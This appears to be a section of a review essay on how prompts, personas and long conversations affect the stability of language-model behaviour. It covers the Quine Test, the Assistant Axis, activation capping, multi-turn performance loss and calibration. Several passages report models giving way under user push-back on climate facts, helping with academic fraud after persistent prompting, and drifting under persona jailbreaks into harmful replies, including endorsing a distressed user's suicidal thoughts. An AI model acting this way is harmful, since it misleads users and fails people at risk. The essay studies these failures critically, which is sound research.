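*Observed upstream alignment in LLMs via recursive constraint* describes such an effect during the design of a national mental health platform. Models given language full of constraints reportedly began refusing proposals that broke them, and kept doing so across hundreds of sessions. This is an anecdote, and one would expect a model that has just read a list of constraints to apply them.

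In a controlled experiment, Lynne Jones gave Claude Sonnet 4 a task about decision governance, with and without a constraint-based structure in the prompt, and measured eight features of its reasoning. Seven differed significantly, and the largest difference, in structural reasoning, was 4.58 standard deviations. The total amount of reasoning did not change detectably. The experiment shows that structured prompts change the style of the answers, at least for one model and one task, but not that the answers vary less when the question is reworded.

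A series of preprints tests the conversation itself as the context. *Context Curves Behavior* (2026) put 30 prompts on philosophy and 30 on heart emergencies to a total of seven models. The models answered with the full conversation so far, with its messages in random order, or with no history. The scrambled history is a control because it contains the same material as the full history, so a difference between the answers in those two conditions has to come from the order.

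The first version of *Context Curves Behavior* reported that most models benefited from history in medicine but not in philosophy. The second version, posted a week later, attributes most of this contrast to differences in method. The philosophy score compared each answer with its question, while the medicine score compared answers given with and without history. Laxman then used the same protocol for both subjects in *Standardized Context Sensitivity Benchmark Across 25 LLM-Domain Configurations* and found similar scores, 0.317 for philosophy and 0.351 for medicine.

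The second version also reports that scores were highest with full history and lowest with none in 14 of 16 combinations of model and subject. However, its tables cover only 13 combinations, and scores are higher with full history than with none in six of them.

*The Structure and Trajectory of Context Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to a test of stability, because it measures how much a model's answers vary over 50 runs. Scrambled history multiplied the variance by an average of 4.2 in medicine and 5.7 in philosophy, compared with no history. Putting the messages in the right order cut the variance to 32 per cent of the scrambled level. Multiplying these averages gives about 1.4 times the no-history variance in medicine and 1.8 times in philosophy, although the preprint describes the two effects as roughly cancelling out. *Engagement as Entanglement* (2026) reports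 lower ratios of 1.20 for medicine and 1.01 for philosophy. On average, then, a coherent history does not make answers steadier than no history.

The averages hide large differences between models. At the last medical prompt, a request for a summary, history multiplied the variance of Llama 4 Scout's answers by 7.46. But without history there is nothing to summarise. If the model responds every time with a request for the missing material, its answers will hardly vary, and almost any set of real summaries will look unstable by comparison.

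There is also a problem with the measures. The series turns each answer into a vector of length 1 and defines similarity as c, the average cosine between pairs of answers. For n such vectors, the total variance is

variance = (1 − c)(n − 1) / n

Under these definitions, variance has to fall when similarity rises. *Engagement as Entanglement* presents a correlation of 0.76 between greater similarity and lower variance as support for its theory, but the definitions largely guarantee such a correlation. *The Structure and Trajectory of Context Sensitivity in Large Language Models* claims that the content of a conversation increases both similarity and variance, which these definitions make impossible for a single set of answers.

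None of these history studies compares paraphrases, so the variance they measure comes from repeating the same prompts. They also lack a condition with unrelated text of equal length, and their similarity scores don't measure whether answers are correct.

### The Quine Test

A quine is a computer program that prints its own code. *The Quine Test* (Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman, 2026) tested whether a model can similarly reproduce its preferences, by writing a description of itself that leads another model to make the same choices. The study used ten models from nine labs, including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

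The models chose one option from each of 110 pairs of short options, such as a memorable rounded figure for a headline or the exact figure with its decimals. Each pair appeared four times, twice in each order. The researchers had started with 200 pairs and kept those where the order of the options rarely changed the models' choices.

For each pair i, let pᵢ be the author's probabilities of choosing each option, and qᵢ those of the model under test. Fidelity is

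F = 1 − average over i of [H((pᵢ + qᵢ)/2) − ½H(pᵢ) − ½H(qᵢ)]

where H is entropy in bits. If the author always takes the first option and the other model takes it half the time, the term in brackets is 0.31. If they always choose opposite options, it is 1, so one complete reversal among the 110 pairs lowers F by 0.009.

When a model answered again under the same plain prompt ("You are a helpful assistant"), its fidelity to its first answers averaged 0.979. Fidelity between two different models averaged 0.892. When each model received its own 500-word self-description as its system prompt, fidelity to its original choices fell to 0.918. That drop is equivalent to about seven complete reversals, and is 70 per cent as large as the drop from replacing the model with another.

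Part of this fall also occurred with the control texts. Fidelity fell to 0.954 with an essay on ocean currents, to 0.943 with a description of everyday scenes, and to 0.926 with another model's self-description, nearly as much as with the model's own. Self-descriptions lowered fidelity more than unrelated prose did, most clearly when compared with factual prose of 500 words or more, but there was no difference at 100 words. Grok 4.3's fidelity fell the most, to 0.843 with its own description, but only to 0.968 with the essay.

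Babu and colleagues also placed each author's description in the prompts of other models, along with several alternatives:

| Text in the other model's prompt | Change in fidelity to the author |
|---|---|
| The author's self-description, 500 words | −0.018 |
| Unrelated prose, 500 words | −0.010 |
| 50 to 57 of the author's choices on other pairs | −0.008 |
| The author's choices on the 110 test pairs | +0.097 |
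| An explicit policy that the author was following | +0.198 |
| The author's self-description, written under that policy | +0.185 |

The last four rows come from one group of three models. Listing the author's choices on the test pairs raised fidelity by 0.046 and 0.062 in two other groups, and brought it to between 0.955 and 0.960 in all three groups.

Policies produced larger gains than lists of choices, but this doesn't mean they work better, because they had more room for improvement. The policies moved the models that wrote them far from their usual choices, so the other models started at a fidelity of about 0.68, compared with 0.86 for the list. If 0.98 is the highest score one can expect, the list closed about 84 per cent of the gap between the starting score and 0.98, and the policy closed about 66 per cent.

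Nothing the researchers tried made ordinary self-descriptions work on average. They varied the length from about 100 to 2,000 words, paraphrased the text, told the author what the text was for, and told the receiving model to answer as the described entity would. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite the descriptions over five rounds, using the receiving model's errors on practice questions. Only one of the six rewritten descriptions beat its original on the practice questions, by 0.006, and it scored 0.169 lower than the original on the test questions.

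A designed context can teach a model a pattern that its designer did not intend. One early failure came partly from the format. When lists of the author's choices always put the chosen option first, the receiving models picked whichever option came first 62.7 per cent of the time, up from 49.5 per cent. Randomising the order and replacing unstable practice questions reduced the loss from between 0.06 and 0.09 to 0.008.

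### Why choices transfer better than character

A policy settles choices that a description of character leaves open. For example, one pair in the test contrasts a nation that puts its own poorest citizens first with one that sends aid wherever global need is greatest. One of the three policies calls for impartial concern for total welfare, which favours the second nation. A description such as "thoughtful, honest and helpful" is compatible with either choice, so a model that receives it will probably choose much as it would have without it.

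That description is invented. The real ones barely distinguished one author from another. Babu and colleagues checked which of two possible authors each receiving model had moved toward, and it was the true author in 46 of 96 cases, compared with 48 expected from guessing. Self-descriptions changed the receiving models' choices more than unrelated prose did, but in 15 of 20 pairs the receiving model ended up further from the author.

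The descriptions were easily long enough to record all 110 choices. Each choice was between two options, so recording them all takes at most 110 bits, or about 14 letters of plain text, and the longest description ran to 2,471 words. So either the models couldn't report their own preferences, or those preferences don't follow a rule simple enough to describe.

Self-descriptions written under a policy succeeded, which fits the first explanation, because the policy was in the writer's context and the model could restate it. But models did no better when they wrote a description from a record of their own stable choices. Fidelity on other questions changed by −0.031 with these descriptions and by −0.008 with a plain list of the choices. This favours the second explanation, since about half of a model's choices did not detectably help other models predict the rest. It also counts somewhat against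 the idea that an assistant is a character whose traits go together. The evidence is not decisive, because the 95 per cent interval for the plain list runs from −0.041 to +0.024, and the receiving models may have missed a pattern.

If this is right, principles in a system prompt should help to the extent that they determine the answer in particular cases. But the Quine Test doesn't show that they make behaviour more stable, because it never reworded the 110 questions. A text could move a model away from its usual choices and still make the new choices less sensitive to wording. The usual choices also depend on the plain assistant prompt. Removing it changed them about as much as the unrelated prose did, with a fidelity of 0.960.

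### Personas

Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, tested seven models with 162 personas, including professions, nationalities and political figures. As a control, they used "helpful assistant" and 29 paraphrases of it, which show how much behaviour changes when only the wording of the prompt changes. Results under these 30 control prompts mostly stayed close to results with no persona, while the 162 personas produced more variation on every model and dataset.

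The largest difference was on TruthfulQA, where GPT-3.5's accuracy was 38.56 points higher with the persona "asexual person" than with "person with fascism ideology". If scores for both sets of prompts followed the same bell curve, the range over 162 prompts would be about 30 per cent wider than the range over 30, which is probably too little to explain such a gap. For GPT-4, the gap between the best and worst personas was only 4.58 points when averaged over three tests. Personas also had a larger effect than other kinds of system prompt inside the models Usama and Chang studied.

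Choosing a persona with expertise in the question's field didn't reliably help. These personas ranked lower on average than no persona in law, computer science and health, but not in psychology.

The exact wording of a persona could also matter. Gemma-7B refused 28.73 per cent of requests when given the persona of a "black person" and 3.00 per cent when given that of an "african-american person". In questionnaires about attitudes, GPT-4 refused three times as often with the persona "homosexual person" as with "gay person". A developer who tested only one label from either pair would be misled about how the model behaves with the other.

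In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a persona attribute's effect in one setting predicts its effect in others. They changed one attribute at a time, such as risk tolerance, and measured the change in the log-odds of choosing one of two answers. An effect of 1.0 would raise an answer's probability from 0.50 to about 0.73. They studied 57 attributes in seven open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, before and after instruction tuning.

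For each attribute and type of question, Zhou and colleagues fitted a multiplier that converts the effect before this training into the effect after it. In two models, OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5, these separate multipliers predicted answers to new questions significantly better than one shared multiplier did, so the effects had some regular structure. But multipliers taken from another model, even with their overall strength adjusted, predicted worse than one shared multiplier in 40 of 42 cases.

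Rewording did similar harm. In all six models tested, multipliers fitted to the new wording worked better than ones carried over from the old wording. Changing only the worked examples did less harm, and the old multipliers were still useful in four of the six models. Zhou and colleagues describe persona effects as predictable but not transferable between prompts.

An attribute can also have less effect when it appears in a longer description. Inside a full personal profile, base models kept only 2 to 10 per cent of the effect the attribute had on its own. For example, a line that raised a probability from 0.50 to 0.73 on its own would raise it only to between 0.505 and 0.525 inside the profile. The length of the profile or the position of the line may explain this, and Zhou and colleagues warn that rounding errors can affect signals this small.

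A persona can also change answers in the wrong direction. On four dimensions of a US opinion survey, models matched the direction of the real difference between groups 57 to 70 per cent of the time, while two halves of the human sample agreed 95 per cent of the time.

### Domain terms and explicit directives

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, looked for words that make prompts more robust. (They are not the Xie and Liang who proposed the Bayesian account of in-context learning.) They had Gemini 2.5 Flash write ten variants of each of 12,000 instructions, for a total of 132,000 prompts including the originals. Some variants were paraphrases, while others added irrelevant background, a different tone, vagueness or typing errors. Qwen-plus answered every prompt, and Grok 4 Fast scored the answers from 1 to 100.

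Instructions with higher average scores also had less variation in score between versions (R² = 0.70). Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law, but part of the relationship is arithmetic. If all eleven versions of an instruction score 90, the mean is 90 and the standard deviation is 0. If one version scores 20 instead, that single low score reduces the mean to 83.6 and raises the standard deviation to 20.1.

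The instructions that scored high and varied little contained more technical terms, such as "algorithm", and more explicit directives, such as "compare and contrast". These words may partly just mark easier kinds of task. The researchers therefore also ran an experiment in which a program added both features to existing prompts. The judge's scores for 2,000 samples per task were:

| Task | Mean score | Standard deviation |
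|---|---|---|
| Code | 77.2 → 83.2 | 13.0 → 7.7 |
| Logic puzzles | 73.5 → 80.3 | 14.2 → 9.5 |
| Format conversion | 80.8 → 84.7 | 11.8 → 8.4 |
| Mathematics | 75.7 → 78.5 | 13.1 → 10.1 |
| Health | 83.5 → 81.5 | 8.7 → 4.3 |
| Creative writing | 78.9 → 72.6 | 9.1 → 4.3 |

Variation fell in all six tasks, but the mean score rose in only four, so only those four meet the definition of stabilising. Xie and colleagues argue that the trade is worthwhile in health, where a dependable answer matters more than an occasional excellent one. There is some support for this in the figures. In health, a score one standard deviation below the mean rises from 74.8 to 77.1, so the weaker answers probably improved. In creative writing, the same measure falls from 69.7 to 68.3, so the added text probably made even the weaker answers slightly worse.

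The experiment compared the new prompts only with the originals, not with rewrites that left out the technical terms and directives. It therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from those two features rather than from careful rewriting in general.

Some of the stability also comes from narrowing the request. In one of the paper's examples, a request for a Python function that sorts a list is rewritten to ask for QuickSort, a particular sorting method. The answers become more alike because the new prompt rules out most of the acceptable answers to the old one. That helps a user who wanted QuickSort, but for anyone else the rewrite settles a choice that the original request left open.

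## Does a designed context keep its hold in a long conversation?

Most of the designed contexts in the previous section only had to shape a single reply. In a conversation, the designed text stays at the top while more and more messages follow it. The model's behaviour can depart from that text in several ways, and a remedy for one may not help with the others. Suppose a clinic instructs its chatbot to ask about allergies before suggesting a medicine. After forty messages, the chatbot may stop asking, which is drift. It may ask but overlook the patient's answer ten messages later, which is a loss of information. Or it may warn a patient against penicillin and then withdraw the warning when he objects, which is yielding to pressure.

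### Why an early instruction can lose influence

An attention head gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1, so each new message competes with the system prompt for that weight. If a head spread its attention evenly, a 100-token system prompt would get 20 per cent of it in a 500-token context and 2 per cent in a 5,000-token context.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, proposed that something like this caused drift in the models of the time. They had two copies of LLaMA-2-70B talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French". At each round they replaced one copy's message with a test question, and a program scored how well the other copy's reply followed its instruction. In the 200 conversations they ran, the copies gradually stopped following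 their own system prompts and began to follow their partner's, which they could only pick up from its messages.

The researchers then tracked the share of attention, π, that one head in the smaller LLaMA-2-7B gave to the system prompt. It stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between turns. Attention spreading evenly over a growing number of tokens can't explain this, because π would then fall with every token, whoever wrote it. In Li and colleagues' simplified model, the hidden states of a chatbot's own words stay in the same narrow region as those of its system prompt, while the user's words add new directions.

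Their remedy, split-softmax, raises the system prompt's share of attention from π to π^k, where k is between 0 and 1, and scales down the attention to everything else. With π = 0.04 and k = 0.5, the system prompt's share rises to 0.2 and the rest falls from 0.96 to 0.80. The model then followed its instructions more closely, but this is weak evidence that fading attention causes drift. Extra attention to an instruction could increase compliance at any point, and split-softmax did better than repeating the system prompt mainly at the start of the conversation, when little attention had faded. Li and colleagues call the fading-attention explanation a hypothesis.

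### An axis from many characters

A model can also drift when it has no system prompt. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how far Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B move from the Assistant, the default persona that their training gives them.

To locate the Assistant, they had each model play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts. Each character answered 240 questions under five different system prompts, which gave 1,200 replies. After a judge model had removed replies that were out of character, the researchers averaged the hidden states in a middle layer over the rest. They did the same for replies in which the model behaved normally. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the two kinds of average:

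v = average Assistant state − average over the characters

The position of a hidden state h on the axis is h · v, where v is scaled to length 1. A higher value means the model is closer to its default persona.

This direction is nearly the same as the main dimension along which the characters differ. Bards and ghosts lie towards one end, reviewers and consultants towards the other, and the order is very similar in all three models (correlations above 0.92). The Assistant is close to one extreme of this dimension but far from the extremes of the others. The researchers found nearly the same dimensions in the base version of Gemma, which fits Marks and colleagues' idea that assistant training brings out a character the model could already simulate.

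Pushing a model's hidden states along the axis changes its behaviour. When told to be a debugger, Qwen normally still gave its name as Qwen, but after a push away from the Assistant it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. The axis captures only part of what a model is doing, since all the character dimensions together explain 19 to 34 per cent of the variation in hidden states across ordinary chat replies.

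### Steady in coding, adrift in therapy

Lu and colleagues next had other AI models play users in four kinds of conversation: coding, writing, therapy-like talk, and philosophical discussion of AI. Each kind had 100 conversations of up to 15 turns, based on five invented users with 20 topics each. They repeated the experiment with Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 as the user.

The tested models stayed within the Assistant's normal range in conversations about coding and writing. In therapy and philosophy conversations, they moved well away from it, whichever model played the user. All four kinds of conversation had the same limit on turns, so length alone can't have caused the shift.

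The latest user message seems to matter a great deal. The researchers could use its text to predict 53 to 77 per cent of the variance in the next reply's position on the axis, but only 10 per cent of the variance in the change from the previous reply. Replies to requests for checklists and technical explanations tended to be near the Assistant, while replies to emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its inner experience tended to be far from it. Some of this predictive power may just come from telling the four kinds of conversation apart, because a message about code is easy to identify as part of a coding conversation.

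One conversation suggests that the movement is reversible. It began with a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safety training) that made Qwen act as a broker of inside information. Questions about the broker's background moved the model further from the Assistant, and requests for ordinary explanations moved it back. After enough of those requests, the jailbreak weakened, and Qwen refused to help obtain a fake passport in half of the reruns, although it had consistently answered the earlier unethical requests.

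### What drift does to behaviour

To measure the effect on safety, Lu and colleagues gave Qwen and the other models a character and an unrelated question, then made a harmful request. They combined 2,750 of these openings with 440 requests. The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more often the model gave a harmful answer to the request, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Distance therefore accounts for only 15 to 27 per cent of the variation between openings. The character matters too, since an angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant but the demon gave more harmful answers. Harmful answers were very rare when the first reply was close to the Assistant.

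In that experiment, a prompt assigned the character at once, whereas the evidence on gradual drift comes from a few simulated conversations. In one, Qwen began by hedging about whether it was conscious and ended by telling a user whose family was worried about them, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In another, Llama failed to recognise that a distressed user was expressing suicidal thoughts and endorsed them. These cases show that drift can end badly, but not how often it does.

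### Capping the movement

Activation capping puts a floor, τ, under the model's position on the axis:

new h = h + max(τ − h · v, 0) v

If τ is 5, the cap moves a hidden state at position 3 to 5 and leaves one at position 7 unchanged. Lu and colleagues applied the cap at every token in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They set τ close to the average for Assistant replies, so the cap probably adjusts many ordinary replies too.

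On 1,100 persona jailbreaks, capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60 per cent. Scores did not fall on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and a few rose slightly. These results probably overstate the method's performance a little, because the researchers chose the layers and the threshold by their results on these same tests. Without the cap, the jailbreaks worked 65 to 89 per cent of the time, so a 60 per cent cut would still leave about 26 to 35 per cent succeeding.

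The evidence for long conversations is again a handful of cases. When Lu and colleagues replayed the troubling conversations with the same user messages but with the cap on, Qwen no longer encouraged the delusions, and Llama recognised the signs of distress. None of the models was a frontier model or wrote out its reasoning before replying.

### When models talk to each other

A human user often brings a conversation back to the task, but another model may not. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When both debaters were copies of one model, their replies started out similar to other models' replies but moved toward a style typical of that model, whatever the topic. When the debaters were different models, each shifted toward the other's style, but not equally. Claude Haiku strongly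 influenced other models, which picked up its habit of commenting on the discussion itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

Ko and Geiping support the claim of separate end states with a score that divides the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread, W, of one model's own. They treat values above 1 as a sign of separation. But if μ is the centre of each set of replies, the score works out as

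score = (W_A + W_B + ‖μ_A − μ_B‖²) / W_A

This score can never be below 1, and two sets that overlap completely, with equal spread, would score 2. The eight models scored between 1.50 and 4.08, so several of the scores are not evidence of separation. The repeat runs are more convincing. Debates with different random seeds ended in similar places, and the models still separated when neither copy had a side to defend.

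Ko and Geiping also recount an extreme case that Anthropic reported in 2025. Over 90 per cent of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 went from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to little more than symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy slightly exaggerates the other's tendencies. If every reply strengthened a tendency by 10 per cent, twenty replies would make it nearly seven times as strong.

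### Requirements that arrive one at a time

Models can also do badly in conversations that don't involve a persona. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 complete instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving maths problems, and split each into pieces. A simulated user then revealed at most one piece per turn. In over 200,000 conversations with 15 models, performance was on average 39 per cent lower than when models received the whole instruction at once. GPT-4.1's score on database queries fell from 93.0 to 46.0.

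When the models received all the pieces of the split instruction as one list, they did 95 per cent as well as with the original, so splitting it did not itself destroy information. Laban and colleagues found that models tended to answer before they had all the requirements, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on their own wrong attempts. They also gave too much weight to the first and last turns and neglected those in between. The two reasoning models did no better than the rest.

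The researchers attribute most of the fall to unreliability and little to lost ability. They ran each conversation ten times. They defined a model's aptitude as the 90th percentile of its scores and its unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16 per cent, while unreliability more than doubled. However, four of the six tasks have only two possible scores, 0 and 100. If a model goes from ten successes in ten runs to six, its 90th percentile stays at 100 and its 10th percentile drops to 0. The measure would count the whole fall as unreliability, even if the model had become worse at the task.

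The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the fall may be different now.

### Do reminders work?

The obvious remedy is to repeat what matters. Laban and colleagues tried this on four tasks, either restating all the requirements so far at every turn or restating them once at the end:

| Model | Whole instruction at once | Same pieces in one list | One piece per turn | Restated at every turn | Restated at the end |
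|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 61.8 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 76.6 |

Restating at every turn recovered 31 per cent of the loss for GPT-4o-mini and 18 per cent for GPT-4o. A single restatement at the end recovered 44 and 52 per cent, in that order, though some of that may come from the extra attempt it gave the model. A final restatement is also hard to use, because nobody knows in advance which turn will be the last.

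The final restatement contained everything in the one-message list, yet scores were 14 to 18 points lower than with the list alone. Since no information was missing, the earlier conversation, including the model's own failed attempts, must have lowered the scores. For this kind of failure, copying the requirements into a new conversation should work better than restating them in the old one.

Li and colleagues compared two ways to reduce drift from a system prompt, repeating the prompt and split-softmax, at strengths that lowered the model's MMLU score by about the same amount. Applying either method more strongly lowered the score further. Repeating the prompt worked better in later turns, but it uses a large part of the context. The comparison was small, with five system prompts in 16-turn conversations.

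These results can't show whether reminders or activation capping works better, because the results measure different things. A reminder can restore any instruction, including one to ask about allergies or to reply in French, whereas a cap on the Assistant Axis only keeps a model near its default persona. If a company wants its chatbot to play a villain in a game, the cap might even weaken that character. Capping also requires access to the model's hidden states, while anyone can write a reminder.

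### Giving way to a user who disagrees

In November 2026, UNESCO (the UN's education and science agency) and University College London published a test of whether models keep correct answers under pressure. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), researchers challenged 15 models' correct answers about climate science, first with simple disagreement, then with claims of expertise, and finally with fabricated evidence. Every model abandoned some correct answers, and some models even endorsed the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change.

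Das (2026) reports in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* puts accuracy on straightforward questions at around 90 per cent before the challenges. So although all 15 models agreed with at least one false claim, more than half of their answers probably stayed correct.

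About eight in ten of the changed answers changed at the first sign of disagreement. If those changes contributed proportionally to the fall, one mild objection accounted for 25 to 28 points, and the claimed expertise and false evidence that followed accounted for only another 6 or 7. Most of the fall happened within one exchange, so it doesn't look like an instruction fading over a long conversation. IBTimes UK attributes the fall partly to training that rewards models for replies that users find agreeable.

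Reminding the model of the facts would probably not help much, because they were already in its recent output. A designed context could instead include an instruction to change an answer only when the user offers new evidence. That might stop the model from changing its answer when the user merely disagrees, but fabricated evidence would still work unless the model could check it. The instruction also needs testing on cases where the model's first answer is wrong, because a model that never changes its answers doesn't help a user who is right.

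A persistent user can get a model to comply without arguing with it. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* describes an experiment in which GPT-5 refused or redirected every request for help with academic fraud when asked once. When the researchers continued the conversation with replies as simple as "can you tell me more", all the models eventually helped with some requests. This could happen even if their resistance never weakened, because a model with a constant 5 per cent chance of complying at each turn would comply at least once in ten turns 40 per cent of the time.

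### Telling the causes apart

Someone who sees a chatbot depart from its instructions can run a few simple checks before choosing a remedy:

| Cause | What to look for | Remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction has faded | Compliance falls even after irrelevant conversation, and a reminder restores it | Repeat the instruction |
| The persona has shifted | It depends on the subject, and routine questions reverse it | Change the subject, or cap the hidden states |
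| Information has got lost | The same requirements work in a new conversation | Start again with a complete list |
| The model has yielded | The answer changes straight after an objection, even in a short conversation | Set a rule for changing answers, and give the model sources to check |

The causes can occur together. In the conversation about consciousness, Qwen drifted away from the Assistant persona while the user kept rejecting its cautious answers, and Lu and colleagues call the result sycophantic. Capping helped there, so some yielding may depend on the persona a model has drifted into. Running the climate test with capping would show whether this also holds for facts.

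## Do training and answer aggregation stabilise behaviour better than prompts?

A developer who can't find a prompt that gives stable results can correct or combine the model's answers, or train the model so that wording matters less. Like a designed context, these methods stabilise behaviour only if they reduce variance across prompt formulations without reducing quality.

### Correcting a prompt's bias

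A prompt can bias a model toward one answer regardless of the question. For instance, if the last worked example is a positive review, the model may be more likely to label the next one positive. Sadrieh describes a remedy called contextual calibration, which measures this bias by replacing the question with a content-free input such as "N/A". It then adjusts the model's probabilities so that every answer to "N/A" would be equally likely.

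Suppose that under one wording, the model assigns "N/A" a probability of 0.7 for "positive" and 0.3 for "negative", and assigns a real review 0.6 and 0.4. Calibration divides the review's probabilities by those for "N/A", giving 0.86 and 1.33, or 0.39 and 0.61 after rescaling, which changes the review's label from positive to negative. If a second wording gives "N/A" equal probabilities and the same review 0.4 and 0.6, the two wordings produce different labels before calibration and the same label after it.

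Batch calibration estimates the lean from real questions instead. For each possible answer, it subtracts the average log-probability that the model gives that answer across a batch. Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, compared it with other remedies on 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks, using eight open models with up to 9 billion parameters. They varied only the layout of the prompt and measured the spread, meaning the gap in accuracy between the best and worst of ten formats. The baseline was an ordinary prompt with two worked examples:

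| Remedy | Models with a significantly smaller spread | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch calibration | 6 of 8 | Higher on all eight | Almost none |
| Averaging over formats | 4 of 8 | Lower | One run per format |
| Training on varied formats | 1 of 8 | Much higher | Training with labelled examples |

Batch calibration works badly when some answers are much more common than others. If 90 per cent of a clinic's messages are routine, a good model will give "routine" a high average probability. Calibration corrects this as if it were bias, which pushes borderline messages toward "emergency". When Seleznyov and colleagues made the most common class 90 per cent of the examples, batch calibration's average rank among five methods fell from second to third, behind the ordinary prompt. Calibrating with a content-free input should avoid this problem because it doesn't depend on the mix of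 questions, but the comparison didn't include that method.

Both kinds of calibration need a fixed list of answers and access to their probabilities. Where those are available, just picking the most probable answer also helps. This reduced variation between formats on all eight models, compared with letting the model write its answer. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation fell from about 16 points to 1.5. Some of that difference may come from scoring, since a written answer had to match the stored one exactly.

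### Combining answers to several formulations

Aggregation puts the same question to a model in several formulations and combines the answers. One method averages the probabilities. For a question x and formulations f₁ to f_N, it picks the answer y with the highest value of

(1/N) Σᵢ p(y | x, fᵢ)

A single bad format can spoil this average, as sometimes happened in the tests by Seleznyov and colleagues. If the correct one of two answers has probabilities of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.05 under three formats, its average is 0.40 and it loses. It would win a majority vote by two to one. But a majority vote can also fail, because it counts only which answer is more probable under each format, not by how much. With probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.99, the correct answer would lose the vote even though its average is 0.63.

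Averaging also needs the model's probabilities, which commercial services don't always provide. Voting needs only the answers, so Seleznyov and colleagues used it for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, both large models of the time. Voting reduced the spread in 19 of 20 combinations of model and task. The average spread fell from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek, while accuracy barely changed. However, using five formulations costs about five times as much as using one.

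The unchanged accuracy isn't surprising, because voting makes the more common answer even more common. If a model answers a yes–no question correctly under 60 per cent of formulations, a majority vote over five random formulations will be right 68 per cent of the time, but if it answers correctly under only 40 per cent, the vote will be right 32 per cent of the time. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, overall accuracy is 50 per cent with or without voting.

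### Three ways to train

Training takes more compute at the start but adds none to each answer. The simplest method trains the model on several phrasings of each example. Other methods also add a penalty to the ordinary training loss, which is higher when the model assigns the correct answer a lower probability.

A consistency loss penalises differences between the model's output probabilities under two phrasings, p and q. The usual measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which the Quine Test also used, without that name, to compare two models' choices:

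JS(p, q) = H((p + q) / 2) − ½ H(p) − ½ H(q)

H is again entropy in bits. If the probability of "emergency" is 0.9 under one phrasing and 0.5 under the other, the divergence is 0.15 bits, on a scale from 0 to 1. The divergence would be 0 if both phrasings gave the same wrong answer with the same confidence, so training must also keep the ordinary loss.

Contrastive alignment works on hidden states. It pulls together the states for two phrasings of the same question and pushes apart those for different questions. With one other question for comparison, the penalty is

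−ln [exp(s₁/τ) / (exp(s₁/τ) + exp(s₂/τ))]

Here s₁ is the cosine similarity between the two phrasings, s₂ is the similarity to the other question, and τ is a constant, typically 0.05. If the other question has the same phrasing and is more similar (s₁ = 0.8, s₂ = 0.9), the penalty is 2.13. If the values are swapped, it is 0.13. The method therefore discourages hidden states from grouping mainly by sentence pattern, as Elazar and colleagues found they did in BERT.

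### When phrasings pull in different directions

Sadrieh tested all three methods on two small models (Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B) and two with 8 billion parameters, training on 48 datasets and testing on 11 from other kinds of task. The finding that 54 per cent of the variability comes from particular pairings of phrasing and question rests on this ratio:

share from pairings = 1 − (gap between the best and worst phrasing overall) / (average gap on a single question)

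Suppose a model answers only question 1 correctly under phrasing A and only question 2 correctly under phrasing B. The gap on each question is 1, but overall accuracy is 50 per cent under both phrasings, so the share is 100 per cent. If the model answers both questions correctly under A and neither under B, the share is 0.

Guessing also produces a high share, because guesses vary on each question but average out over many questions. This may partly explain why the share reached 88 to 93 per cent for Qwen3-0.6B on ANLI and WiC, two language tests that are hard for such a small model. For Qwen3-8B, the average over all the tests was 41 per cent.

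Sadrieh then looked at training. Each phrasing produces a gradient, which determines how far and in which direction to change each parameter, and ordinary training averages these gradients. In Llama 3.2-1B, the gradients from at least two phrasings had opposite signs for 57 per cent of the parameters, and averaging cancelled about a fifth of the gradients' length.

A method called Prompt-TIES merges the gradients differently. It sets the smallest fifth of each phrasing's values to zero, finds the direction with the larger total for each parameter, and averages only the values in that direction. The table shows the last two steps for two invented parameters, with each number giving the change that would improve the answer under that phrasing:

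| | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Phrasing A | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| Phrasing B | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Phrasing C | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Ordinary average | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Merged | +0.5 | +0.55 |

For the second parameter, the positive values total 1.1 and the negative ones 0.5, so the method ignores phrasing B and averages 0.9 and 0.2.

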